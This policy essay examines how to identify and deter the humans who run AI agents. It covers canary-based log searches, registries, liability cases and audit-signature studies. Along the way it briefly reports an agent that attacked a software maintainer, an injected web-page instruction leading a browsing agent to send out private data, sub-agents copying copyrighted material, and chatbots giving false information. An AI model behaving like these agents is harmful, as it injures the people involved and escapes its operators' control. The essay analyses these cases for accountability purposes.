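When nobody has registered the agent, the evidence needed to find its operator usually exists but is split between the victim and the vendor. The victim can see what the agent does but not which account it runs on. The vendor can see the account and the text that goes into and out of its model, but not what the agent does with the results. Investigators can combine this evidence by hand, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they connected their separate inquiries into the July break-in. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) accept that ordinary investigation can solve single cases, but they are concerned that it takes too long to repeat for every incident, so they propose a quicker way to match the victim's evidence with the vendor's.

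Suppose an unidentified agent keeps sending messages to the theatre's help desk. The theatre complains to a body that vendors have agreed to deal with, such as a platform's abuse team or the police. That body arranges for the next reply to contain an invented reference number. The agent has to pass the reply to its model to answer it, so the vendor's log records the number with the time and the account. The body then asks each participating vendor to search for the number in a few minutes of its logs. A vendor that finds it can warn the account holder, slow the agent down or suspend the account. It can also give the result to the investigators, who may need a legal order to get the customer's details.

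Chocron and colleagues call the planted signal a canary. The simplest kind is an exact string, such as a reference number, which is easy to search for but can be lost by accident. Speech-recognition software may mishear it in a phone call, or an agent may summarise a web page or shorten its record of a long conversation before the model sees the text. The researchers therefore also use "semantic" canaries, which are features of content that can survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, a message's topic or a page's layout.

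One such feature can't identify anybody, since many callers are angry. The investigators instead choose several features at random from a long list, keep the choice secret from the operator, and ask the vendor for sessions that contain most of them. If each feature occurs in 20% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others, the chance that an ordinary session contains at least four of five chosen features is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 0.7%.

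### How often the search finds the right session

The tests covered three kinds of agent. For agents that converse with people, the researchers generated 200,000 artificial twelve-turn conversations and left about 180,000 unmarked to measure false matches. For agents that collect web pages, they marked some pages in a sample of 10,000 real ones and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. The third kind of agent tried to break into fifteen websites built for practice.

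Searching for exact strings recovered every reference code that the researchers put into a conversation and every random identifier that they planted in the practice sites' responses. On web pages, success depended mainly on whether the string reached the model. Ordinary extraction software kept nearly all of the best-placed visible strings, and more than 60% remained even when another language model had condensed the page first.

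The features of content gave less certain results. The table shows the settings that Chocron and colleagues selected for searches with five chosen features.

| Type of agent | Features required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Break-in exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

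Requiring more features to match reduces false matches but misses more of the right sessions. For web pages, requiring all five cuts the false-match rate from 10.6% to 2.0%, but finds only 86.3% of the marked pages. The figures for break-ins are based on only 150 unmarked sessions, so each false match changes the rate by 0.7 percentage points. In the web and break-in tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The researchers didn't compare examples of equal length.

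At a false-match rate of 1.5%, a vendor searching 10,000 conversations active during the window would find about 150 unrelated ones alongside the right one. A stricter rule that Chocron and colleagues tested, which requires six of nine features to match, cuts the false matches to 0.20%, or about 20 conversations, and finds the right one 79% of the time. A large vendor may well have more than 10,000 conversations running, which would increase the number of false matches.

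Repeating the exercise would help a good deal. If investigators planted new features three times and errors were independent, the right account would match every time in about 90% of cases, and the chance that at least one of 10,000 innocent accounts would also do so would be about 3%. Errors probably aren't independent, because an innocent account that handles angry customers all day will look like a match each time investigators plant another angry customer. Chocron and colleagues sensibly treat the output as a ranked list for the vendor's staff to review. One semantic match is not enough evidence to suspend an account, let alone publish a name.

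Searching for the exact string may be enough to find careless operators, who matter most to the argument about supervision. They have no particular reason to hide from a search, and a random code that appears in one account's log at the right minute is strong evidence that the agent was run from that account. Detection is weaker against people who try to defeat it.

### What the search needs

The method works only if the agent uses a hosted model and the vendor keeps logs that connect each call to an account and searches them honestly. The investigators must also be able to get the agent to read something and know roughly when it did. That is easy if the agent answers messages. If it chooses where to go, they have to predict where it will go next and place the material there. A wrong guess produces no lead, but it doesn't implicate anyone. The method doesn't need the operator's cooperation,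 and the vendor keeps the request secret from them.

These conditions would probably have held for MJ Rathbun. The agent kept working for six days after the attack and dealt with comments on its open requests, so GitHub could have placed a code in one of those comments. Because the operator used several vendors, GitHub would have had to ask each of them, but the one that handled that comment would have had the code in its log. If the operator had reached the model through a reseller such as OpenRouter, the company running the model might have found only the reseller's account, and the reseller would have had to search its own records for the customer.

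The affair's publicity would have complicated the trace, because any agent that read the same thread for someone else would also have left the code in its own vendor's log. A private message, or several codes placed at different times, would have made the result more reliable.

The protocol is a research proposal, and it depends on vendors being willing to staff the reviews, check who is asking and risk annoying paying customers. A search leads only to an account, and how easily the vendor can link that account to a person depends on what information it asked for when the customer signed up.

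### When the link leads to the wrong person or to nobody

People can use accounts and registrations that belong to someone else. A thief can copy the key that an agent uses to call its model, and a friend can lend or sell an account. In either case, a delegation credential, a registry or a log search may correctly identify the registered holder, even though that person never gave the agent an instruction. Cybernetica's demand for authentication as strong as an ID card would make theft harder but wouldn't prevent lending. Estonia's limit of one agent per person could make lending more attractive, because people who don't want an agent will have an unused registration to offer.

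A search can also correctly identify an agent's operator when somebody else has redirected the agent. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a browsing agent that reads an instruction hidden in a web page and starts sending out private data. Naming the operator is useful because the operator can switch the agent off, but it gives little evidence about whether the operator was at fault.

When agents start other agents, the trail back to a person gets longer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's models, a group of small open-source agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small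 agents no longer exist, every company insists that its system behaved properly, and the approval came from an agent that nobody will claim. The elements of this scenario resemble existing products. The paper cites one model whose makers say it can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

Delegation credentials could handle part of this. Each agent could sign a narrower delegation for every agent it starts, so that a verifier could follow the signatures back to the user. Hadfield and colleagues similarly say that an identity system must track an agent's genealogy, whether the agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. If one participant, such as the mapping service, doesn't sign, the trail ends at that service, which may be responsible or may only have relayed what somebody else sent.

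The clearest gap in tracing is agents whose models operators run on their own machines. No vendor can search the logs, and Chocron and colleagues exclude these agents from their method. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that anyone can download an open-weight model and use or modify it beyond its developer's control. In November 2025 they put such models less than a year behind the best closed ones and said the lag had shortened.

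Chocron and colleagues reply that most operators, including many criminals, choose hosted models because these are more capable and easier to use than running their own. That is a fair answer for the most demanding tasks, but their own break-in agent ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, a model small enough for one graphics card, and solved 46% of the practice challenges when nothing interfered with it. Writing an unpleasant blog post about a maintainer takes less skill. If vendors began tracing agents routinely, some operators would have a new reason to run models on their own machines, and those who most wanted to avoid being found would presumably switch first.

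### Which human to name

Even with a complete trail, someone must choose which people to link to an agent's action, because several usually contributed to it. Arbel and colleagues call a connection between an AI's action and a human principal "thin identity", and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. They think the law should connect each action to the people most able to control the agent. A court may later decide that those people owe nothing, but someone has to identify them before it can consider the matter.

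Asking who had the most control is a good test, and the answer isn't always the same person. The user chooses the task but may understand very little of what follows, like the user in the story about the slow connection, who declined to read the technical details. A firm that deploys agents for its customers decides which tools they have, how fast they may work and when they must ask for approval. The developer shapes how the model tends to behave everywhere, but a company that hosts a model sees only the calls to it, not the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world.

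In the earlier example of the theatre's crashed booking page, Ms Hall had the most control over the harm if she told her agent to check prices every second. If she asked for a daily check and the platform's software kept retrying after an error, the platform had the most control. If the same model overwhelmed websites for thousands of unrelated customers who had given it sensible instructions, its developer would probably have had the most control. In Rathbun's case, the obvious person to name first is the operator, who gave the instructions and discouraged questions. But the instruction file was mild, so the model's developer also has some explaining to do.

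If a register has space for only one name, the person responsible for an agent must be chosen before anything has gone wrong, and the choice will sometimes be a bad one. The agent profile that Hadfield and colleagues propose is better because it records the principal, the company providing the agent and the underlying models. But when three parties are listed, each can assume that another is watching the agent. A sensible compromise would keep all three on file and make one of them, normally whoever can stop the agent fastest, responsible for answering complaints.

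Arbel and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, to create "A-corps", companies that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and the law would recognise a contract or a loan only if the agent presented it. The owners could then be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. This works well for transactions, since a seller would refuse a deal without the certificate, but less well for the harm that Shambaugh suffered, because an agent needs no certificate to insult somebody or overload a server. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates.

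They also doubt that naming humans will be enough. They argue that as agents work for longer with less monitoring, human owners will be unable to control much of what the agents do, so the law should give the agents incentives directly. The premise is worth taking seriously even if one is sceptical about fining software, because putting an owner's name on an agent's work won't make the agent behave better if the owner can't control it.

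### Identification all the time or after a complaint

Making every agent show its operator's name wherever it goes would be the simplest way to ensure that victims can find the operator, but it would also produce a detailed record of people's lives. An agent that books medical appointments, compares loans and applies for jobs reveals as much about its owner as the owner's own browsing would. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to a passport that records where its holder went and what they did there, and they consider centralised registries a particular risk. They add that ordinary people may have to keep proving that they are not agents. Meunier and Major had similar worries about tying signing keys to individuals.

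Log searches avoid most of this. Operators don't register or reveal anything in advance, and the investigators never see unrelated sessions because the vendor does the searching. But the vendor has to keep a readable record of what its customers' agents did, and a semantic search runs a classifier over every session in the time window, nearly all of which belong to people nobody has accused of anything. Some sessions will match by accident, and an employee will then look at those customers' accounts. Chocron and colleagues describe vendors as already storing account-linked logs and screening traffic for safety, so the additional intrusion may be modest, depending on how long vendors keep the logs and how often anyone searches them.

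Both a pseudonymous registry and a log search also let someone identify the people behind agents. A company could file a complaint to find out who runs an agent that collects its prices, and an official could do the same with an agent that is helping a journalist. The safeguards therefore have to restrict who can ask for a name as well as protect the data. Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and keep a record of them for auditors. Hadfield and colleagues would require due process before anyone opened the escrow.

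For most everyday contact between agents and websites, naming the person behind an agent only after a complaint seems better than identifying everyone in advance, because very few visits cause harm. The case for identifying people in advance is stronger where harm is severe or hard to undo. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter identification before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological material. In those cases, learning the name a week later may be too late to help.

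The two methods also miss different people. A registry can cover an agent on a home computer if its owner registers it, while a log search can identify an unregistered owner who uses a vendor. Neither method can trace an unregistered agent on its owner's own machine, so a site operator worried about such agents has to rely on limiting what any stranger can do.

If a victim only wants the agent stopped, as Shambaugh did, a vendor or registry could pass the request on to the operator or suspend the account without disclosing the operator's name. A suspension would be only a minor inconvenience, though, if the operator could just open another account.

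## When a named operator can expect to pay

Being identified harms an operator only if someone then closes their account, tells other people what the agent did, or takes them to court. The prospect of this will make operators careful only if they think it likely enough, and bad enough, to justify the effort of supervising the agent.

### Becker's model of deterrence

Economists usually analyse such choices with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the original article, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. He writes the value that a person expects from an offence as

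EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is what the offender gains, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the chance of conviction, and U is how much the person values a given sum. A risk-neutral person minds a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 exactly as much as a certain loss of $10. For such a person the expression reduces to Y − pf, so only the product of p and f matters. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment would not change their behaviour.

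Becker intended the model to cover tax evasion and traffic offences as well as robbery, and he treated crimes as one group among the many activities that impose costs on other people. It therefore suits cost-shifting by agents quite well. But an operator like MJ Rathbun's is deciding how closely to watch an agent, which is different from deciding whether to commit an offence. It also helps to divide Becker's single probability into three, because naming operators affects only one of them. The operator's exposure for each incident is then

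E = d × a × c × L

- **d** is the chance that somebody notices the harm.
- **a** is the chance that they trace it to the operator.
- **c** is the chance that somebody then pursues the operator.
- **L** is the loss that the operator suffers as a result.

An operator who thinks only about money will pay for supervision if it costs less than the exposure it removes. Naming operators raises *a* and doesn't change the other three terms.

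### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in any month, and supervision would cut this to 1%. Suppose also that people notice four incidents in five (d = 0.8) and pursue the operator in one traced case out of five (c = 0.2), and that an operator who is pursued loses $100,000. If tracing succeeds only one time in ten, the operator's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $1,600 per incident. Supervision lowers the monthly chance of an incident by one percentage point, so it saves the operator an expected $16 a month.

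A naming scheme that always worked would raise a from 0.1 to 1 and the exposure to $16,000. The table shows what this operator would do if offered basic supervision for $100 a month or thorough supervision for $500 a month, assuming for simplicity that both prevent the same number of incidents.

| Tracing | Pursuit | Exposure per incident | Monthly saving | Worth $100 a month? | Worth $500 a month? |
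|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | $1,600 | $16 | No | No |
| Certain | 1 in 5 | $16,000 | $160 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10 | Certain | $8,000 | $80 | No | No |
| Certain | Certain | $80,000 | $800 | Yes | Yes |

Supervision that costs $100 a month becomes worthwhile once the operator's exposure passes $10,000, and supervision that costs $500 a month once it passes $50,000. Naming the operator raises the exposure above the first threshold but leaves it far below the second. Even with perfect tracing, someone would have to pursue at least five of every eight traced incidents before the operator would choose to spend $500.

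If the victim's loss is also $100,000, supervision prevents an average of $1,000 of harm a month. At $500 a month, supervision would cost less than the harm it prevents, but the named operator would still decline it because they expect to bear only 16 cents of each dollar of harm.

Because of this multiplication, naming also has less effect on operators whom people can already find. If victims could already trace an operator half the time, naming would at most double that operator's exposure, compared with the tenfold rise in the example. Naming would have the largest effect on operators who are nearly untraceable now, if a scheme could reach them, but they are also the most likely to stay out of a voluntary register or run a model at home.

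Naming could plausibly also raise c among victims who already want to sue, since a victim who doesn't have to pay an investigator has more money left for a lawyer. The saving makes little difference to people who have no reason to pursue the matter.

### Certainty and severity

A government could reach the same $16,000 without naming anybody, by leaving tracing at one in ten and raising the penalty to $1 million. In Becker's model, this approach is even preferable if offenders are risk-neutral. Catching people takes police and court time, whereas a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously. In practice, though, many operators could not pay $1 million, and Becker himself mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict.

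Research on crime gives another reason to prefer better tracing. Becker cites figures for seven serious crimes across American states, in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the size of the punishment. In *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, Nagin finds serious flaws in the studies of that period. They could not separate the effect of fearing prison from the effect of locking offenders up, or show whether punishments were changing crime rates or crime rates were changing punishments. Nagin nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion from later work, though about being caught rather than convicted. He argues that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

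Nagin relies on five studies for the effect of punishment. In a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction, a modest effect for so severe a threat. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies of young people reaching the age when adult courts try them and punish them more heavily found no convincing evidence that they offended less. In one, young men thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but their own accounts of their behaviour showed no clear change.

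A review of how people perceive the risk of punishment, published by NSI (2024), ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is more cautious about speed, which researchers have rarely measured. He points out that its effect is unclear even in theory, because some people would rather get a punishment over with.

This evidence supports raising a rather than L, but an operator can be named without being caught. Nagin describes certainty as a series of conditional probabilities, much like d, a and c, and warns that equal improvements at different stages may not deter people equally. An arrest does harm in itself because family, friends and employers may hear about it, and this harm can far exceed the legal penalty. An entry in a register of agents has no such effect until somebody uses it. The researchers in the trial with unpaid fines called their result "the miracle of the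 cells", which Nagin takes as a reminder that certainty deters only when something unpleasant is certain to follow.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these findings to operators. Nearly all the evidence concerns deliberate crime. A police officer on a street corner can deter a burglar because the burglar sees the officer while deciding whether to break in. An operator whose agent is running overnight is asleep, and made the important choices days earlier while writing instructions and deciding which actions needed approval. The prospect of being traced would have a comparable effect only if the operator had it in mind while making those choices.

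Operators also need some idea of their exposure before it can influence them. A company with a lawyer may estimate it reasonably well. A hobbyist who has never heard of anyone paying for an agent's behaviour will probably guess that it is close to zero, even if a register names them. In crime studies, a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a longer sentence does, and the same is probably true of operators. But the size of the effect in those studies is a poor guide to how much more operators would supervise their agents.

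### Harm spread over many victims

The chance that anyone will pursue the operator depends heavily on how the harm is distributed. Suppose Ms Hall's ticket-comparison agent checks the websites of 2,000 theatres so often that it costs each of them £5 in extra server capacity. The total is £10,000, but few theatres would notice an extra £5 on a monthly bill. A manager who did notice would spend more than £5 worth of time writing a complaint. Both d and c are close to zero, so Ms Hall can expect to pay almost nothing, even if her name is on every request.

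Now suppose that the agent crashes one theatre's booking page and that theatre loses the whole £10,000. The theatre will almost certainly notice, and a loss that large gives it a good reason to pursue Ms Hall. If it has a 0.9 chance of noticing and a 0.5 chance of then pursuing her, and she would have to repay the full loss, putting her name on the requests gives her an expected cost of £4,500. The agent does the same amount of damage in both cases, but naming her gives her a financial reason to supervise it only when one theatre bears the whole loss.

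With so many victims, somebody might complain out of irritation. If each of the 2,000 theatres had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of complaining, the chance of at least one complaint would be about 86%, but a single theatre could recover only £5.

A single complaint becomes useful if it reaches somebody who can act for all the theatres. Cloudflare, for example, might filter traffic for several hundred of them. If it confirmed the problem and slowed the agent on every site it protects, Ms Hall would lose far more than £5. A registry that collected complaints could do something similar. When harm is spread thinly across many victims, it matters at least as much that somebody adds up the damage as that the operator is named.

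Google's AI search summaries cause both kinds of harm, and their operator is publicly known. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of summaries and, based on more than five trillion searches a year, estimates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most of the errors are benign, and few people would sue over a wrong opening time. But one summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he sued in Ontario.

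In the formula, a was already 1 for all of these errors, but only the rare serious ones gave anyone a reason to pursue Google. An operator that fears the serious cases can still end up reducing the trivial ones if the same remedy works for both. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes of every kind, whereas a filter that blocked only accusations of crime would not correct wrong opening times. The operator has little financial reason to choose the more accurate model just because it also helps people who will never complain.

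Open-source maintainers are mostly in the same position as the 2,000 theatres. Each unwanted pull request takes a volunteer a few minutes to handle, and no volunteer will hire a lawyer over that. The harm to Shambaugh was large and he was its one obvious victim, but he asked the operator only to contact him and shut the agent down. His case suggests that serious harm doesn't always make legal action likely.

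### Exclusion, reputation and lawsuits

A name makes three main consequences possible, and they differ in who can impose them and how long they take.

| Consequence | Who can impose it | Typical time | What the name adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from a service | The website, platform or vendor | Seconds to days | The operator can't easily return under a new account |
| Loss of reputation | Anybody with an audience | Hours to days | Blame reaches a person whom others know |
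| Legal liability | A court or tribunal, after somebody sues | Months to years | The victim knows whom to sue |

Exclusion is the easiest penalty to impose. A service can exclude an account without knowing whose it is, but knowing the owner's name makes the exclusion last. Rathbun's operator could have replaced a blocked account in minutes, but a vendor that checked its customers' identities could have refused the same person again. A pseudonymous identifier would work just as well, provided each person could have only one. How much the exclusion hurts depends on the operator. Losing access to one large shop could ruin a price-comparison business, while a hobbyist might just do something else.

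Excluding agents quickly also makes mistakes more likely, since a site can act on suspicion. If a stranger hijacks an agent and a site excludes it, the operator may have no practical way to appeal. A company may also exclude agents because they help customers find lower prices elsewhere, which has nothing to do with how carefully their operators supervise them.

Operators lose reputation only if the public learns their names, so the registries that keep names private would remove most of this pressure along with the risk of harassment. For individuals, loss of reputation may be the largest part of L. The Ars Technica reporter who published false quotations lost his job, though no court was involved. However, how much reputation an operator loses depends more on who notices than on how much harm the agent did. If Rathbun's target had been an unknown programmer, the same post might have had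 no consequences for a named operator.

Of the three consequences, only legal liability can compensate the victim, and courts try to match the payment to the harm. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, which lowers c. Operators can face all three consequences, so their expected loss is the sum of each one's cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agent's misconduct, once traced, gives a small business a one-in-two chance of an exclusion that would cost £4,000 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a £50,000 judgment. The exclusion adds £2,000 to the expected loss and the lawsuit adds £500. Nagin's findings suggest that the smaller, more likely penalty may deter operators even more, compared with the lawsuit, than these figures imply.

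### California's law on autonomous agents

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, bars operators from trying to avoid paying for harm by arguing that the agent caused it autonomously. The bill applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

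AB 316 changes less than it may sound, because it creates no new duty or penalty. Californians were already responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". If Rathbun's operator were named and sued in California, they could not defend themselves just by saying "the agent did it", but they could argue that nobody would have expected a mild instruction file to produce an attack on a maintainer.

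Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain why the surviving arguments may matter more than the one California removed. They imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not do the copying, did not know about it, and may have had no practical way to supervise it. Each of these facts weakens a different claim under copyright law, so an agent's autonomy can protect a user even when the user's identity is known. This could reward neglect, since a user who set up no means of supervision could claim to have had no control.

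Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the agent's goals, its ability to predict outcomes and its safety measures as evidence about the humans who built and used it. This would help a victim who can obtain the agent's instructions and logs. Courts differ on how much care they require, and some rules make a person pay without proof of carelessness.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its chatbot came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot wrote that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider such requests after the journey.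 Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 in total, applied for the reduction within a week, and got no refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that Air Canada was responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

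Air Canada was easy to identify, and Moffatt complained for months before bringing a case without a lawyer. Even so, the order to pay came 15 months after the chatbot conversation. If one misled passenger in ten went that far and won a similar sum, each error would cost the airline about C$81 on average. The law firm Lerners notes that the amount was tiny for Canada's largest airline but that the decision was embarrassing. The publicity probably hurt a company of that size more than the payment did.

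Moffatt's complaint got some response from Air Canada a year before the tribunal's order. In February 2023, after Moffatt emailed a screenshot, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

Moffatt's case would help Shambaugh only a little. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. More importantly, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. A third party has no such relationship with the operator and would have to establish a duty another way. The chatbot also gave out information only on its owner's website, whereas an agent can act on other people's websites.

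Other courts have reached different results, so a named company could expect the outcome to depend on where the victim sues. Willison (2026), in *AI and Liability*, quotes Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that Google is liable for errors in its AI summaries. They argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because a company that employed human writers would be responsible for their mistakes. In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court heard a case about a chatbot that invented a university campus and then promised the user compensation when he challenged it. The court held that the output was a service and not a product with independent liability. Li (2026), in *Can you sue AI for lying?*, reads the ruling as a "no" to the title question.

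### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most important American ruling on agents in 2026 concerned Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can shop for users. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law on unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. In March a district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon could refuse the assistant access even though Amazon's customers had agreed to it.

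On 4 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its reasoning that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore considered the user to be the person who accessed Amazon's computers, and found Amazon unlikely to win a claim that Perplexity had accessed them. It ruled only on the meaning of "access" in these laws and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for ordinary civil wrongs.

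The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains that the court relied partly on the fact that Comet passes information from the screen through the user's own device. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on a company's servers. Eric Goldman, whose blog carries McCarthy's article, adds that a software provider could become the legally relevant actor if it did enough to help its users, and that nobody yet knows how much is enough. This uncertainty makes it hard for either the user or the provider to estimate L.

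The case also shows how slowly a lawsuit can affect an agent, even when one of the world's richest companies sues a business with a known address. Temporary stays kept the March injunction from ever taking effect. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

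The court read the law narrowly partly because it worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users, who are the operators here, criminally liable for using an agent. But it also identified the user as the person who accesses the site, which raises the question of whether Amazon could sue the user instead. Amazon already knows who its customers are, so a would be close to 1 once it had recognised the agent. However, c would probably be very low, because a shop has little to gain from suing people for buying things. Closing their accounts would be much easier, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

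## What happened when people had to put their names to their own conduct

Nobody has yet measured whether operators supervise their agents more closely once other people can find out who runs them. But governments and websites have often attached names to work or speech that used to be anonymous. Researchers have studied these changes as natural experiments, since the rules were changed for reasons other than research. They compared what people did before and after, and compared the people affected with similar people who weren't.

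The comparison group is needed because conduct also changes for other reasons. If audits improve by five points in a country where auditors start signing their names, and by four points in similar countries where they don't, the signatures probably account for only one point. Economists call this subtraction a difference-in-differences analysis. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the signatures, which nobody can check directly.

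### British audit partners sign their reports

An audit is an outside accounting firm's check on a company's accounts. One of the firm's partners leads the audit and has to challenge the company's managers, even though the company pays the firm's fee. The published report often used to carry only the firm's name. Because the partner's team does most of the checking, naming the partner is partly a test of whether people supervise others' work more carefully when they are named.

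British audit partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British audits before and after the change, and British companies with similar ones in the United States and other European countries. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so Carcello and Li looked for indirect signs of it.

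In the first year of signatures, abnormal accruals fell. Accruals are amounts that count towards a year's profit although the cash has not yet moved, such as a sale on credit. Researchers predict a normal level from facts such as the company's sales, and treat a large gap between the prediction and the accounts as a hint that managers have adjusted the profit. That year, fewer companies met an earnings threshold, and auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts. One would expect all three changes if partners had become harder to persuade.

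Audit fees rose too, though very slightly. The American audit regulator reported in the Federal Register (2016) that they went from $475,900 to $477,000, an increase that was statistically significant after Carcello and Li controlled for differences between companies and auditors. The regulator also noted two weaknesses in the study. Britain introduced several other audit and reporting rules at the same time, and the data come from the financial crisis.

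Later researchers disagree about whether the British rule improved financial reporting. Liu (2020), in *Real and accrual-based earnings management*, looked at companies that had only just met an earnings target, where managers are most likely to have adjusted the figures, and found no significant change. Liu could reproduce Carcello and Li's fall in abnormal accruals only by leaving out controls for other ways of managing profits. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compares British companies with companies in four European markets that had introduced signatures earlier, and reports a deterioration, with abnormal accruals going up.

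### American partners appear on a form

US accounting firms have had to name the partner in charge of each public company's audit since 31 January 2017. They file the name on Form AP with the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing. The report itself still carries only the firm's signature.

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found better audits and higher fees in the rule's first year. Cunningham and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, got a partly similar result when they compared each company with itself a year earlier, but most of the improvement disappeared when they added two comparison groups.

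The first group was large companies (167 in 2016) that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and kept a record of it online. Form AP gave the public no new information about these partners, so if naming improved audits, the other companies' audits should have improved more. The second group was companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect.

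Compared with these groups, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. The exception was that companies recorded bad news in their accounts sooner, relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4% compared with the companies that had already named their partners, but not compared with the second group.

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how large an effect they could have missed because they had too little data. For abnormal accruals, measured as a share of a company's assets, the 95% confidence interval in the first comparison ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The British study had reported a fall of 0.041. An effect that large would very probably have shown up in the American data, but a smaller one might not have.

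A more serious limitation is that the American study covers only the first year. Companies usually correct their accounts long after the mistake, and in this sample the correction came on average 786 days after the start of the period it covered. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had to use a model's estimate of the risk of misstatement instead of actual corrections. A partner's record also takes several years to become informative, so the study could not capture any effect of that record.

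### Why the British and American results differ

American partners may already have been as careful as accountability could make them, as the accounting firms argued when they opposed the rule. The company's audit committee knows who the partner is, the partner's own firm reviews the work, the regulator can punish partners individually, and investors can sue. Britain doesn't allow class actions, so its partners probably had less to fear from lawsuits and more room to improve. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, studied the Netherlands, where partners had no tradition of signing, and found no significant improvement either. They speculated that Dutch partners were already accountable enough.

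The two countries also attached the name differently. The American regulator proposed a personal signature in 2009 and stressed the psychological effect of signing. Accounting firms objected that a name in the report would expose partners to lawsuits, and the regulator eventually settled for the separate form. In its Federal Register notice, the regulator said it had tried to reduce any effect on auditors' liability. A partner named on a form designed to avoid legal consequences has little new to worry about. But Dutch partners signed the report itself without any visible effect, so a signature alone is evidently not enough.

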